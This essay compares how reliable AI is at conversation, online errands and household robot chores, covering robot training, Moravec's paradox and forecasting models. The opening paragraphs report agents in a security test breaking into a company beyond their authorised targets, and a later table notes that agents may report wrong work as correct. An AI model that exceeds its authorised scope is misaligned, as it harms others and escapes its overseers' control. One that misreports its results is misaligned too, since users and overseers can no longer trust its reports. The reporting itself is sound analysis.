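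Agents may also go beyond what they are authorised to do because a task is difficult or impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then based a test on the incident to see whether a model would go beyond its authorised targets when it got stuck. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

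This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test on its own model, and a score of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model that behaves well in 100 independent cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. Good behaviour in one model also doesn't guarantee it in the next. In late September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

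These failures are worse than ordinary mistakes because the damage can exceed the price of the errand. An agent that orders the wrong £10 cable wastes £10, but one that publishes an access key while ordering the right cable could cost its user far more. Success rates don't reflect this risk unless testers check for it.

### How a model moves a robot

Household robots have to do physically what a software agent does with clicks. Many of the newest ones use a vision-language-action model, which developers typically build by taking a neural network that has learned to connect pictures with text and training it on recordings of robots moving.

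To make these recordings, people steer a robot through a task. At Stanford University, where the researcher Moo Jin Kim works on a model called OpenVLA, an operator controls each robot arm with a joystick and repeats the task 50 or 100 times, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT can help write an essay*. For each moment, the computer stores the camera picture $o_t$, the instruction $\ell$, and the movement $a_t$ that the operator made next. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the operator's movements as likely as possible:

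$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid o_t,\ell)$$

The robot's model learns to predict the next movement in the same way that a language model learns to predict the next word. The original version of OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers, which cover the position and angle of the robot's hand and whether the hand is open. It divides the range of each number into 256 steps, and the network picks one step for each number, much as a language model picks each word from its vocabulary.

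The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture, and chooses again. In a demonstration for a reporter, Kim's robot received a typed request for trail mix with green sweets and nuts. It found the right container, picked up a scoop, and slowly delivered a very small portion.

When a robot learns by copying people, small mistakes can compound. If it grips a towel slightly too far to the left, the towel may hang in a way that none of the recordings show. The network is then more likely to choose a bad movement, which makes the next picture even less like the recordings. Developers therefore often also record people correcting mistakes, or let the robot practise by itself.

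Robot training data is scarce because a person has to produce every recording on a real robot. Large networks can also be too big to run on the robot's own computer. Physical Intelligence, co-founded by the Stanford researcher Chelsea Finn, used a separate computer in the apartment to work out the robot's movements and send them to it.

### Housework in unfamiliar homes

Testing a towel-folding robot in a home that wasn't in its training data is more useful than testing it in its developers' laboratory, where it may have encountered the same table and towels hundreds of times.

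Physical Intelligence published such a test in April 2025. A wheeled robot with two arms put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, and tidied a bed, in three real homes it had never seen. The company described its methods in a research paper, which other researchers can examine. But it scored the robot on the share of steps completed, which is closer to OSWorld 2.0's partial score than to its strict one. A robot that gets most of the dishes into the sink earns most of the points. Its owner still has to deal with the remaining dishes, but they are less of a problem than errors in a form that is mostly right.

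In September 2026, the American company Figure published the best success rate that counts only fully completed tasks. It tested a humanoid robot running a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that were new to the robot. The robot had to put scattered toys and other objects in a basket, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. It completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure says the robot worked without direct human help and could recover from its own mistakes.

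Figure had trained the robot for these three tasks in other places and used a fixed version of the model for each. The test therefore shows that a robot can do a familiar chore in a new home, but not that it could do one nobody had taught it, such as cleaning an oven.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and haven't been peer-reviewed. Their precision depends on the number of trials. If Figure ran one trial in each home, the true success rate could plausibly be between 38% and 74%. With ten independent trials in each home, the range would be about 50% to 62%. Figure also chose the chores, and it had a commercial reason to choose ones its robot does well.

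Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a version trained in the same way but without a large collection of data on human behaviour. That version completed only 9% of trials, while Helix 2.5 completed slightly more than half. This suggests that progress on chores could come quickly when developers find the right data. But Figure made both versions for the comparison, so the gap doesn't show how much its robots improved from one year to the next.

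If a robot makes the bed successfully 56% of the time and each day is independent, it would get through a week without a failure about 2% of the time. But days in the same home probably aren't independent. The robot might succeed every time in a home with a low bed and a light blanket, and fail every time next door, where the bed stands against a wall. An average over 30 homes doesn't show how reliable the robot would be in a particular home. A household-robot test with twenty attempts in each home, like Li and colleagues' office test, would help buyers a lot.

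### Towels in a laundry and metal in a factory

Robots are much more reliable when their surroundings stay the same. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports that a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, picking white towels out of a heap and folding them. The robot worked at 68% of a human worker's pace, and the company claims it succeeded 99.5% of the time. Gobano also says the robot noticed and corrected its mistakes without human help.

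This is the closest any of these robots has come to meeting the laundry forecast in the 2016 survey, in which AI researchers expected a machine to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2022. In 2026, the robot was still slower than a person, and it was folding towels, which are much easier to fold than shirts with sleeves and buttons.

Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, had a similar advantage at a BMW factory in South Carolina in 2025. It put sheet-metal parts in place for welding and moved more than 90,000 of them in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network for the pilot. Unlike laundry, metal parts also keep their shape when a robot picks them up.

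Much of the gap between Gobano's 99.5% and Figure's 56% probably comes from the difference between a fixed workplace and a stranger's home, though the tasks and companies also differ. A laundry can arrange everything around the robot and give it the same towels all day, but few people would rebuild their bedrooms so that a robot could make the beds.

### When a person is controlling the robot

Some robots that appear to do housework are controlled remotely by a person. 1X sells early access to its humanoid robot NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. The company promises basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert for tasks the robot can't yet do alone. Popular Science describes NEO attempting laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it.

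When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the NEO robot in October 2025, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person was controlling it from another room, so the test didn't measure NEO's AI. But it suggests that better AI alone wouldn't have made the robot quick, because even a person had trouble loading a dishwasher with its hands and cameras.

Remote control can still be useful, because the owner gets some chores done and the company gets recordings to train the next model. But the owner also lets a stranger look around the house, and the company has to pay that stranger. A success rate for such a robot means little without the amount of human help, such as minutes of remote control per hour of work.

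A company's video of a robot making a bed well shows that the robot can do it at least once, perhaps after many failed takes. The video shows the robot's best performance, like the best poem picked out of a hundred. Buyers need to know its average performance in homes like their own.

More of that evidence may come from paying customers. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported in October that a San Francisco company was betting on humanoid robots for a home-cleaning service. Such a service could count how often a human cleaner has to finish the job, which would measure reliability better than any of the demonstrations.

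### What a mistake costs

People may accept less reliability from a household robot than from an agent that handles their money, because mistakes in many chores are minor or easy to fix. A badly folded towel is easy to notice and refold, and owners of robot vacuum cleaners put up with dust in the corners. Chores that involve glass, heat, stairs, pets or small children are exceptions, because one mistake could do serious harm.

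The best figures for conversation, errands and chores come from different tests with different standards, so the percentages alone are a poor basis for ranking the three. Studies of ordinary chat rarely count right and wrong replies, so the nearest available measure for conversation is the MIT study of written answers to job tasks. Its 70% figure is only slightly higher than Opus 5's success rate on single office tasks, but a bad answer usually does less harm than a bad payment.

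| | Best measured reliability | Cost of a typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 70% of written answers to job tasks were usable without changes (best models, summer 2025) | A minute of reading and another request, but more if the user believes something false |
| Errands: short computer tasks | 90% of tasks that take a person about two minutes | A wrong setting or order, usually easy to correct if the user notices |
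| Errands: office tasks | 66.5% of single attempts; 47.5% of tasks right in all twenty attempts (Claude Opus 5) | A wrong refund, booking or customer record, which the agent may report as correct |
| Errands: long computer tasks | About 32% of tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours | An incomplete or wrong claim, and up to several hours of checking and repair |
| Chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% of whole tasks (Figure's own test of tidying, towels and beds) | A few minutes to finish the job by hand, or occasionally a breakage or an injury |
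| Chores in a fixed workplace | 99.5% of towels, at 68% of human pace (Gobano's own figure) | One towel to fold again |

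## Why language came before practical skill

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox and often use it to explain why chatbots can write sonnets while robots struggle to make a bed.

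### Moravec's evidence and explanation

By 1965, computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers, and Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the result was a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and they often failed completely. Years later, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players when a person typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

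Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Nobody finds this impressive, because everyone can do it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people still aren't very good at it. In *Mind Children* he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, chess seems difficult because human brains are badly organised for it, a problem computers don't have.

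Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. As an example of the gap in arithmetic, William Shanks spent several years in the 19th century calculating 707 digits of π by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec also compared the nerve cells of the retina with computer-vision programs and concluded that matching a whole brain would take about ten trillion operations a second.

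A good gaming graphics card can now do several times that, so computing power can't have been the only thing missing. Moravec had expected the first general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010. He thought they would start in factories, eventually reach some homes, and perhaps clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients.

### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers would have to rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other, but the sample is difficult to choose.

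AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, because people show that the skill is possible. They are also interested in tasks that are hard for people and easy for computers, such as searching the web, because these are useful. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is or playing tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading a script that nobody has deciphered.

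This selection alone can create the paradox. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of these four kinds. Across all 400, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI, so the correlation is 0. If researchers leave out the 200 uninteresting tasks, every remaining task is either hard for people and easy for AI, or easy for people and hard for AI. The correlation is then −1, although the AI hasn't changed.

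Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec admired reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks. But such programs work only in small worlds with complete rules. Anywhere else, reasoning requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI, so reasoning isn't easy for AI either. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the skills that evolved earlier.

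Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox misleads people into expecting superhuman reasoning too soon and feeling safe about robots. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Then, around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind this in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but they didn't yet have suitable chips. He sees no reason why robotics couldn't have a similar breakthrough.

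### Comparing conversation with chores

Some measurements of AI progress use fairer samples of tasks, and they don't show the paradox. In Mertens and colleagues' broad sample of job tasks, AI did slightly worse on the ones that take people longer. The decline was much steeper in METR's software tasks. If tasks that are hard for people were generally easy for AI, it should have done better on the longer ones. But a long task isn't always a difficult one, and neither study included physical work, where the paradox should be most visible.

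Narayanan's objection is therefore a good one against the paradox as a general law, but not against the narrower claim that AI could hold a conversation before it could do household chores. That claim compares two particular abilities, so it can't result from selective sampling. But people discuss these two because the contrast is striking, so the claim is a poor guide to which ability will come next.

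The paradox also explains the narrower claim less well than it seems to. It contrasts skills people find hard with skills they find easy, but most people find both conversation and laundry easy. A four-year-old can chat for hours without having been taught grammar. If the skills people find effortless are the hard ones for machines, conversation should have come late too.

The evolutionary version fits better, because people began to talk much more recently than animals began to see and move. However, it doesn't fit vision. Seeing is far older than speech, but machines became good at recognising objects about ten years before ChatGPT. Common sense is also hard to fit. In 1991 Moravec complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he grouped common sense with perception and movement among the abilities that computers most lacked. Chatbots have since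 learned enough of it to avoid that mistake, from text rather than physical experience.

Moravec made at least one good prediction using reasoning similar to the paradox, though Narayanan writes that the paradox has no predictive power. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec wrote that computers might soon automate most of people's informational needs while people still did the cleaning, repair and transport. Waymo has since automated some transport, but Moravec's prediction about cleaning was better than that of the researchers who in 2016 expected AI to do laundry before it could write a school essay.

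### Text is plentiful and robot recordings are scarce

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different possibility in an exchange about Moravec's forecasts (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Researchers in several fields of AI blamed their slow progress on how much knowledge they had to put into their programs. If they were right, Hanson wrote, there was no particular reason to expect abilities to keep up with computing power.

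Developers no longer type this knowledge in by hand, but their models still have to get it from somewhere. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion. Physical Intelligence trained π0, its 2024 robot model, on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced a robot model called GEN-0 and put its training data at 270,000 hours. A token is about three-quarters of an English word and people read about 250 words a minute, so the text can be converted into hours of reading:

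| Model | Training data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens of text | 15 million hours of reading |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens of text | 750 million hours of reading |
| π0 | Recordings of robots | 10,000 hours |
| GEN-0 | Recordings of robots | 270,000 hours |

An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of movement. A robot's cameras record far more raw data than a page of text contains, but most of each image repeats the previous one.

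A comparison with children suggests that robots are limited by how little they learn from each hour of data, as well as by how little data they have. A four-year-old who is awake for twelve hours a day has lived through about 17,500 waking hours, and she can pick up toys in a house she has never visited. GEN-0's recordings are fifteen times as long. Language models also learn less efficiently than children. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while GPT-3 had about 225 billion, or 2,250 times as many. Language models could learn this inefficiently and still succeed because people had already written so much. If robots are equally inefficient, matching the four-year-old would take nearly 40 million hours of recordings, about 150 times as many as GEN-0 had. This is a rough guess, because movement might be easier or harder to learn than language.

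If practical skill lags behind language mainly because data is scarce, the gap should close as companies collect more recordings from robots in customers' homes, or find a substitute for them. The best evidence for this is how much Figure's robot improved in the company's own tests once it had data on human behaviour.

Simulation is another possible substitute. In 1991 Moravec imagined a robot practising beef Stroganoff many times in a simulated kitchen before cooking the real thing. He expected this in the 2020s, but warned that good simulators would take a large community of researchers a long time to build, because they need details such as how much force it takes to turn a tap.

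The same reasoning puts online errands somewhere in between. The internet contains millions of reviews of train journeys but very few recordings of the clicks people made to buy the tickets. However, web pages are mostly text, so a software agent can use much of what its language model has already learned.

### Work that a program can mark

Narayanan suggests that reasoning may be limited by a lack of ways to check it. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can give a language model immediate and accurate marks on millions of legal arguments.

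AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. This fits the speed-up Epoch AI found in measures built on mathematics and programming, and Claude's rapid improvement on automatically marked office tasks. If so, AI should get better at errands quickly once developers build enough practice versions of shops, banks and booking sites. It should also get better at persuading people, since developers can measure whether opinions changed, but its insight into society should lag behind.

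Conversation came before chores because there is more text to train on than robot recordings. Automatic checking doesn't explain the order, since no program can reliably tell a good conversation from a dull one. Pre-training avoids this problem because a computer can check each predicted word against the actual next word in the text, but it can check predictions against robot recordings in the same way.

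Checking matters more when robots learn by trial and error. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A robot that folded one towel a minute would need 84 years to fold 44 million, and a person or machine would also have to unfold each towel afterwards. Even a hundred robots would need ten months, which helps explain why developers find simulation attractive.

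Robots also need a way to detect that they are failing. In a passage reproduced in biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children*, Moravec describes a program for a robot that fetches a cup. If the robot finds a closed door that it can't open, it knocks until someone lets it in. He suggested giving it a weak "pain" signal each time it repeated itself, so that it would eventually get bored. One reader of the book objected that this would be a bad feature in a robot meant to wake somebody up. Whether a robot should keep knocking depends on what its owner wants, which is much harder to check automatically than the result of a chess game.

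### Mistakes that people forgive

A bad poem does less harm than a bad payment or a dropped glass, so part of the gap may reflect what mistakes people will tolerate rather than what AI can do. If so, the gap should shrink when mistakes do less harm. For example, a bank could let an agent prepare payments but hold them for a day, and a shop could let it cancel any order within an hour. The popularity of programming agents fits this explanation, because programmers can test new code before using it and restore the previous version if it fails.

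Self-driving cars also fit this pattern. Narayanan uses Waymo as an example of how slowly new technology spreads. The company began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, but most people couldn't ride in one of its cars until recently. Some of the delay surely came from technical problems, but a company also has to be much surer of a product that can kill someone than of one that writes poems.

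The harm that mistakes can do explains the delay in errands better than the delay in chores. Agents already do much of the work in errands, but people still have to supervise them. A badly folded towel does almost no harm, so if tolerance for mistakes decided the order, folding towels should have been one of the first things AI did for people. Medical questions should have come much later, because a wrong answer can do serious harm, yet people were asking chatbots about their symptoms years before a robot could fold a towel in an unfamiliar home.

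### Where companies put their effort

A company can give a new chatbot to a million more people by renting more computers. Putting a $20,000 robot like 1X's NEO into 100 million homes would require building $2 trillion worth of robots. Investors who want quick returns therefore have a reason to prefer software.

Moravec (1998) admitted that household robots were the big exception to his earlier near-term forecasts, which were otherwise fairly accurate. In 1988, several small companies were making robots for cleaning, security and transport that followed fixed routes by sensing walls and special markers. He had hoped that sales of these robots would pay for the development of ones that could see and roam freely. But customers didn't want them, the companies "fizzled", and the expected funding never came.

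The technical problem may instead have caused the lack of money, if customers avoided those robots because they couldn't do much. The lack of money probably then made the technical problem last longer.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, set out a mathematical version of the argument for a single training run. Each training step affects some abilities more than others. Let $W_i$ be the total training effort that goes into ability $i$, and let $B$ be the whole budget. Then, leaving out small errors, the gain $G_i$ in each ability satisfies

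$$\sum_i W_i = B,\qquad \alpha W_i \le G_i \le \beta W_i$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. With a fixed budget, more effort on code leaves less for everything else, unless the abilities overlap so that training one also improves another. Shu and Wei predict that adding a training goal for a neglected ability would revive it.

They haven't measured any of this, and their conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that gains are roughly proportional to effort. Their point about overlap is still useful, because many robot models start as networks trained on pictures and text, so some of the money companies spent on chatbots has also helped robots.

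If practical skill has lagged for lack of effort, the recent investment in humanoid robots should produce quick progress. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution, because Alphabet spent heavily on them for many years before Waymo had much of a service to sell.

### Whether language needs a body

Some roboticists think the gap shows something deeper about language models. In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, a book chapter that Brown University announced in April 2026, David Watkins and Stefanie Tellex argue that Turing was wrong to treat language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence. Their concern is grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to.

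In *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, Tellex and Watkins (2026) give the example of a *Star Wars* chess set that Tellex bought her nephew. She and her nephew couldn't tell which piece each figure represented, such as whether Chewbacca was a bishop or a knight. ChatGPT couldn't reliably tell from a photograph either, and asked for clarification. Tellex and her nephew picked up the figure and saw from the symbol printed on its base that it was a knight.

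They call this an information-gathering action. They want robots to keep track of what they don't know, using a method that gives a probability $b(s)$ to each possible state $s$ of the world. When the robot takes an action $a$ and observes $o$, it updates the probability. For something that stays the same during the action, such as the identity of a chess piece, the rule is

$$b'(s)=\frac{P(o\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(o\mid s',a)\,b(s')}$$

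Before anyone touches the Chewbacca figure, "bishop" and "knight" might each have a probability of one half. Looking at its face doesn't change these probabilities, but turning it over raises the probability of "knight" to nearly 1. A robot using this method can work out that turning the figure over is worth the effort.

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argued that language models struggled with physical common sense because they had no experience of the world. It proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which judges would compare how machines, people and other animals deal with the physical world. Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the "symbol grounding problem", argues in *Vector Grounding?* that a model with only text is like someone using a dictionary in which each definition leads only to more words. He thinks a model that was also a robot, and could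 recognise and handle real objects, might avoid this problem.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a disagreement about how much a system can learn from text alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network can predict text well only by learning about the world the text describes. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Mitchell leans towards their view, but she accepts that text contains an enormous amount of information about the physical world.

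In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) reply that a machine needs grounding but can get it without a body. They imagine a language model that tries to earn money online by selling small programs and fixing other people's code. It learns what works from whether customers pay, so its words have consequences outside the text. A person helps it get past checks for bots but supplies no ideas. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but they don't think intelligence requires physical intuition. Rapaport (2026) defends Turing differently, arguing that whether people take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is.

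A robot needs physical intuition to fold laundry, so Ma and Narayanan's reply defends the idea that chatbots can be intelligent but doesn't show that chores are any easier to automate. Their reply is more relevant to errands, because an agent with a browser already has the kind of grounding they describe, in that it can click on something and see what happens.

In OSWorld 2.0, the agents often guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their results. They could have used a mouse to open the old claim form or reread an email, which is the same kind of action as turning over the chess piece. So a lack of hands can't be the whole reason that AI systems fail to look for missing information, though Tellex and Watkins may well be right that practical skill depends on looking for it.

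## What forecasting models predict for the weak areas

Agents might learn to look for missing information next year or in twenty years. To predict AI's progress on errands and chores, forecasters mostly use one of four kinds of model, each of which assumes a different relationship between AI's weak abilities and its strong ones.

| Kind of model | Inputs | Main assumption | Errands | Chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
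| One index of general ability | Scores on many tests, combined into one number | Each task becomes possible at some level of the index | Improve steadily along with everything else | No direct prediction, because the tests don't involve robots |
| A separate time horizon for each domain | The length of task AI can do in each domain, and how fast it grows | Each domain keeps its own pace | Improve fast, from a low starting point | Improve somewhat more slowly |
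| AI speeds up AI research | How much AI helps researchers, and how much harder new discoveries get | Automated researchers can fix AI's weaknesses | Stay weak for a while, then improve very quickly | Follow later, because somebody has to build and test robots |
| The weakest component limits the task | AI's level in each ability, and what each task requires | Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another | Stay unreliable until the last serious weakness goes, then jump | The same, with touch and grip among the possible weaknesses |

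### Extending one index

The simplest method is to plot one measure of general ability over time and extend the line. On one such chart, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, labelled GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then extended the line straight to an automated AI researcher. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls this the clearest example of someone expecting AI's unevenness to go away.

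The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more careful measure. It stood at 167 in September 2026 and had been gaining about 14 points a year, so the same line reaches 195 in September 2028. Turning that into a forecast for an errand takes a curve such as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $C$ is the system's score, $D$ is the difficulty of the errand and $a$ sets how steeply success rises.

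This assumes that one number is enough to describe a system. If so, two systems that do equally well on one task have the same score and should do equally well on every other task. But in Li and colleagues' office tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well in retail, while Sol was far ahead in car insurance, which a single number can't explain. An index may still predict the average over hundreds of different tasks, because some of these differences cancel out, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any particular task.

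The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a similar limitation as a forecast of robots doing housework. It groups five scenarios by whether AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or beats experts at virtually all of them. Folding laundry isn't mainly a cognitive task, so these levels don't indicate whether a robot could do it.

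### Extending each domain separately

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) doesn't give the scenarios probabilities or present them as the OECD's official view.

As one input, they took METR's estimates of AI's time horizon in several domains and extended each one under four scenarios. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it continues, the doubling time stays the same, and if it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The last four columns show the length of task that AI would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030.

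| Task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Writing software | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
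| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without human help | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

A 14-day web task would take a person more than eight ordinary working weeks, because each day here means 24 hours of work. The 14-day length comes from doubling two and a half minutes thirteen times over about five and a half years.

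The forecasts for digital work that assume progress stalls are already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and by February 2026 METR had measured a software horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, three times the stalled forecast for 2030. Whether progress is slowing or continuing at the same rate is harder to tell. If the starting horizon for computer use describes early 2025, steady doubling would bring it to a little over an hour by late 2026. The best agents completed about a third of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, which take a median of 1.6 hours. That roughly fits steady doubling, but XLANG Lab deliberately chose difficult tasks, and the result would also fit a modest slowdown.

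Task length matters less for chores. Hardly any take two days, and making a bed takes a few minutes. Figure's robot completed 56% of its tasks in unfamiliar homes, so it arguably already had a horizon of a few minutes for three chores it had trained on. But its owner needs a robot that makes the bed nearly every time.

The success curve that METR fits to software tasks gives a rough idea of how long that might take. Raising success on a fixed task from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by 99, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of $99^{1/b}$, where $b$ is the steepness of the curve. In METR's software results, $b$ is between about 0.58 and 1, so the horizon would have to double 6.6 to 11.4 times. At six months per doubling, the robot would need between three and six years. A web errand that an agent now completes half the time would need about three to five years at five months per doubling.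 Both estimates assume that the software curve applies to these tasks, and the one for the robot also assumes that performance improves as fast in real homes as in simulation.

If progress slows, Hobbs and colleagues expect AI to do long physical tasks in simulation, but real robots to stay mostly in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses. They also score AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Language starts at 3 and robotic intelligence at 2. By 2030, language and robotic intelligence are at 4 and 2 if progress slows, 4 and 3 if it continues, and 5 and 4 if it accelerates.

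Robots stay behind in all four scenarios because Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the different abilities would keep improving at roughly their current relative speeds, so the scenarios aren't independent evidence that robots will lag. They also describe variants in which this assumption fails. In "Simple Robots", general progress slows but robots learn to cope with clutter and changing light. In "Digital-Only AI", rapid progress continues on computers while physical skill barely improves, so AI could do Maciejewska's tax return but not wash her dishes.

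The nine experts interviewed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, mostly described a 2030 consistent with slowing or continuing progress. They expected digital assistants to improve faster than robots, but had little confidence in their dates.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The accelerating scenario is a simple version of a model in which AI helps to build better AI. Let $d$ be the first doubling time and $r$ the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

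$$T_n=d\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1})$$

If $r$ is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. If $r$ is 0.9, all the doublings together take no more than $10d$, however many there are. The formula then gives tasks of unlimited length after 50 months for web navigation (about 2029), 60 months for the robot arm (about 2030), and 200 months, or nearly 17 years, for driving.

So "over a month" in the table comes almost entirely from the choice of 10%, which Hobbs and colleagues admit is fairly arbitrary. They calculate that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

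Better AI lowers $r$ by helping researchers work faster, but $r$ rises because the easiest discoveries come first. Spending more on chips also shortens the doubling time, so a faster trend shows that AI is driving its own progress only if the speed-up is larger than the extra money and computing power can explain.

Hobbs and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much AI helps. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, coding assistants let developers finish 26% more tasks. In a different trial, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them faster. These trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate how much later agents help. They also cover only programming, which is just one part of research.

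Suppose that 60% of the time in a robotics project goes on programming and analysis and 40% on running robots. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole project goes only

$$\frac{1}{0.6/10+0.4}\approx 2.2$$

times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only 2.5 times as fast. If a good simulator cut the robot time to 10% of the original project, and programming and analysis took up the other 90%, the same tenfold help would make the project about five times as fast. The people who expect automated research to solve laundry therefore need simulators or robot factories as well as clever software.

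In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, AI takes over programming at a leading AI company, then research speeds up, and robots arrive in large numbers only after AI has far surpassed human researchers. On this view, robots' poor record on chores today is weak evidence about what they will do in the 2030s, because most of the work on robots hasn't started yet and AI will do it.

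### When the weakest ability limits the task

An agent booking a holiday has to understand the request, remember the budget and plan the order of the bookings. The forecast depends heavily on whether excellent language skills can make up for bad planning.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a formula that covers both possibilities. For each ability $k$ that a task needs, they subtract the level the task demands from the level the system has, which gives a margin $m_k$. With $K$ abilities, they combine the margins as

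$$z=\alpha-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

and the chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\alpha$ shifts all the chances up or down. When $\tau$ is close to 0, $z$ depends on the average margin, so strengths make up for weaknesses. When $\tau$ is very large, only the smallest margin matters.

In a hypothetical errand, a system has a margin of 4 in language, 2 in memory and −2 in planning, and $\alpha$ is 0. The table shows what happens if developers improve either language or planning by 2.

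| | Strengths compensate ($\tau$ near 0) | In between ($\tau=1$) | Weakest ability decides ($\tau$ very large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 79% | 28% | 12% |
| Language improves by 2 | 88% | 28% | 12% |
| Planning improves by 2 | 88% | 72% | 50% |

If strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, it doesn't matter which ability developers improve. Otherwise, an AI may get better at conversation for years and still fail to run an errand, and a single improvement in planning may suddenly let it succeed.

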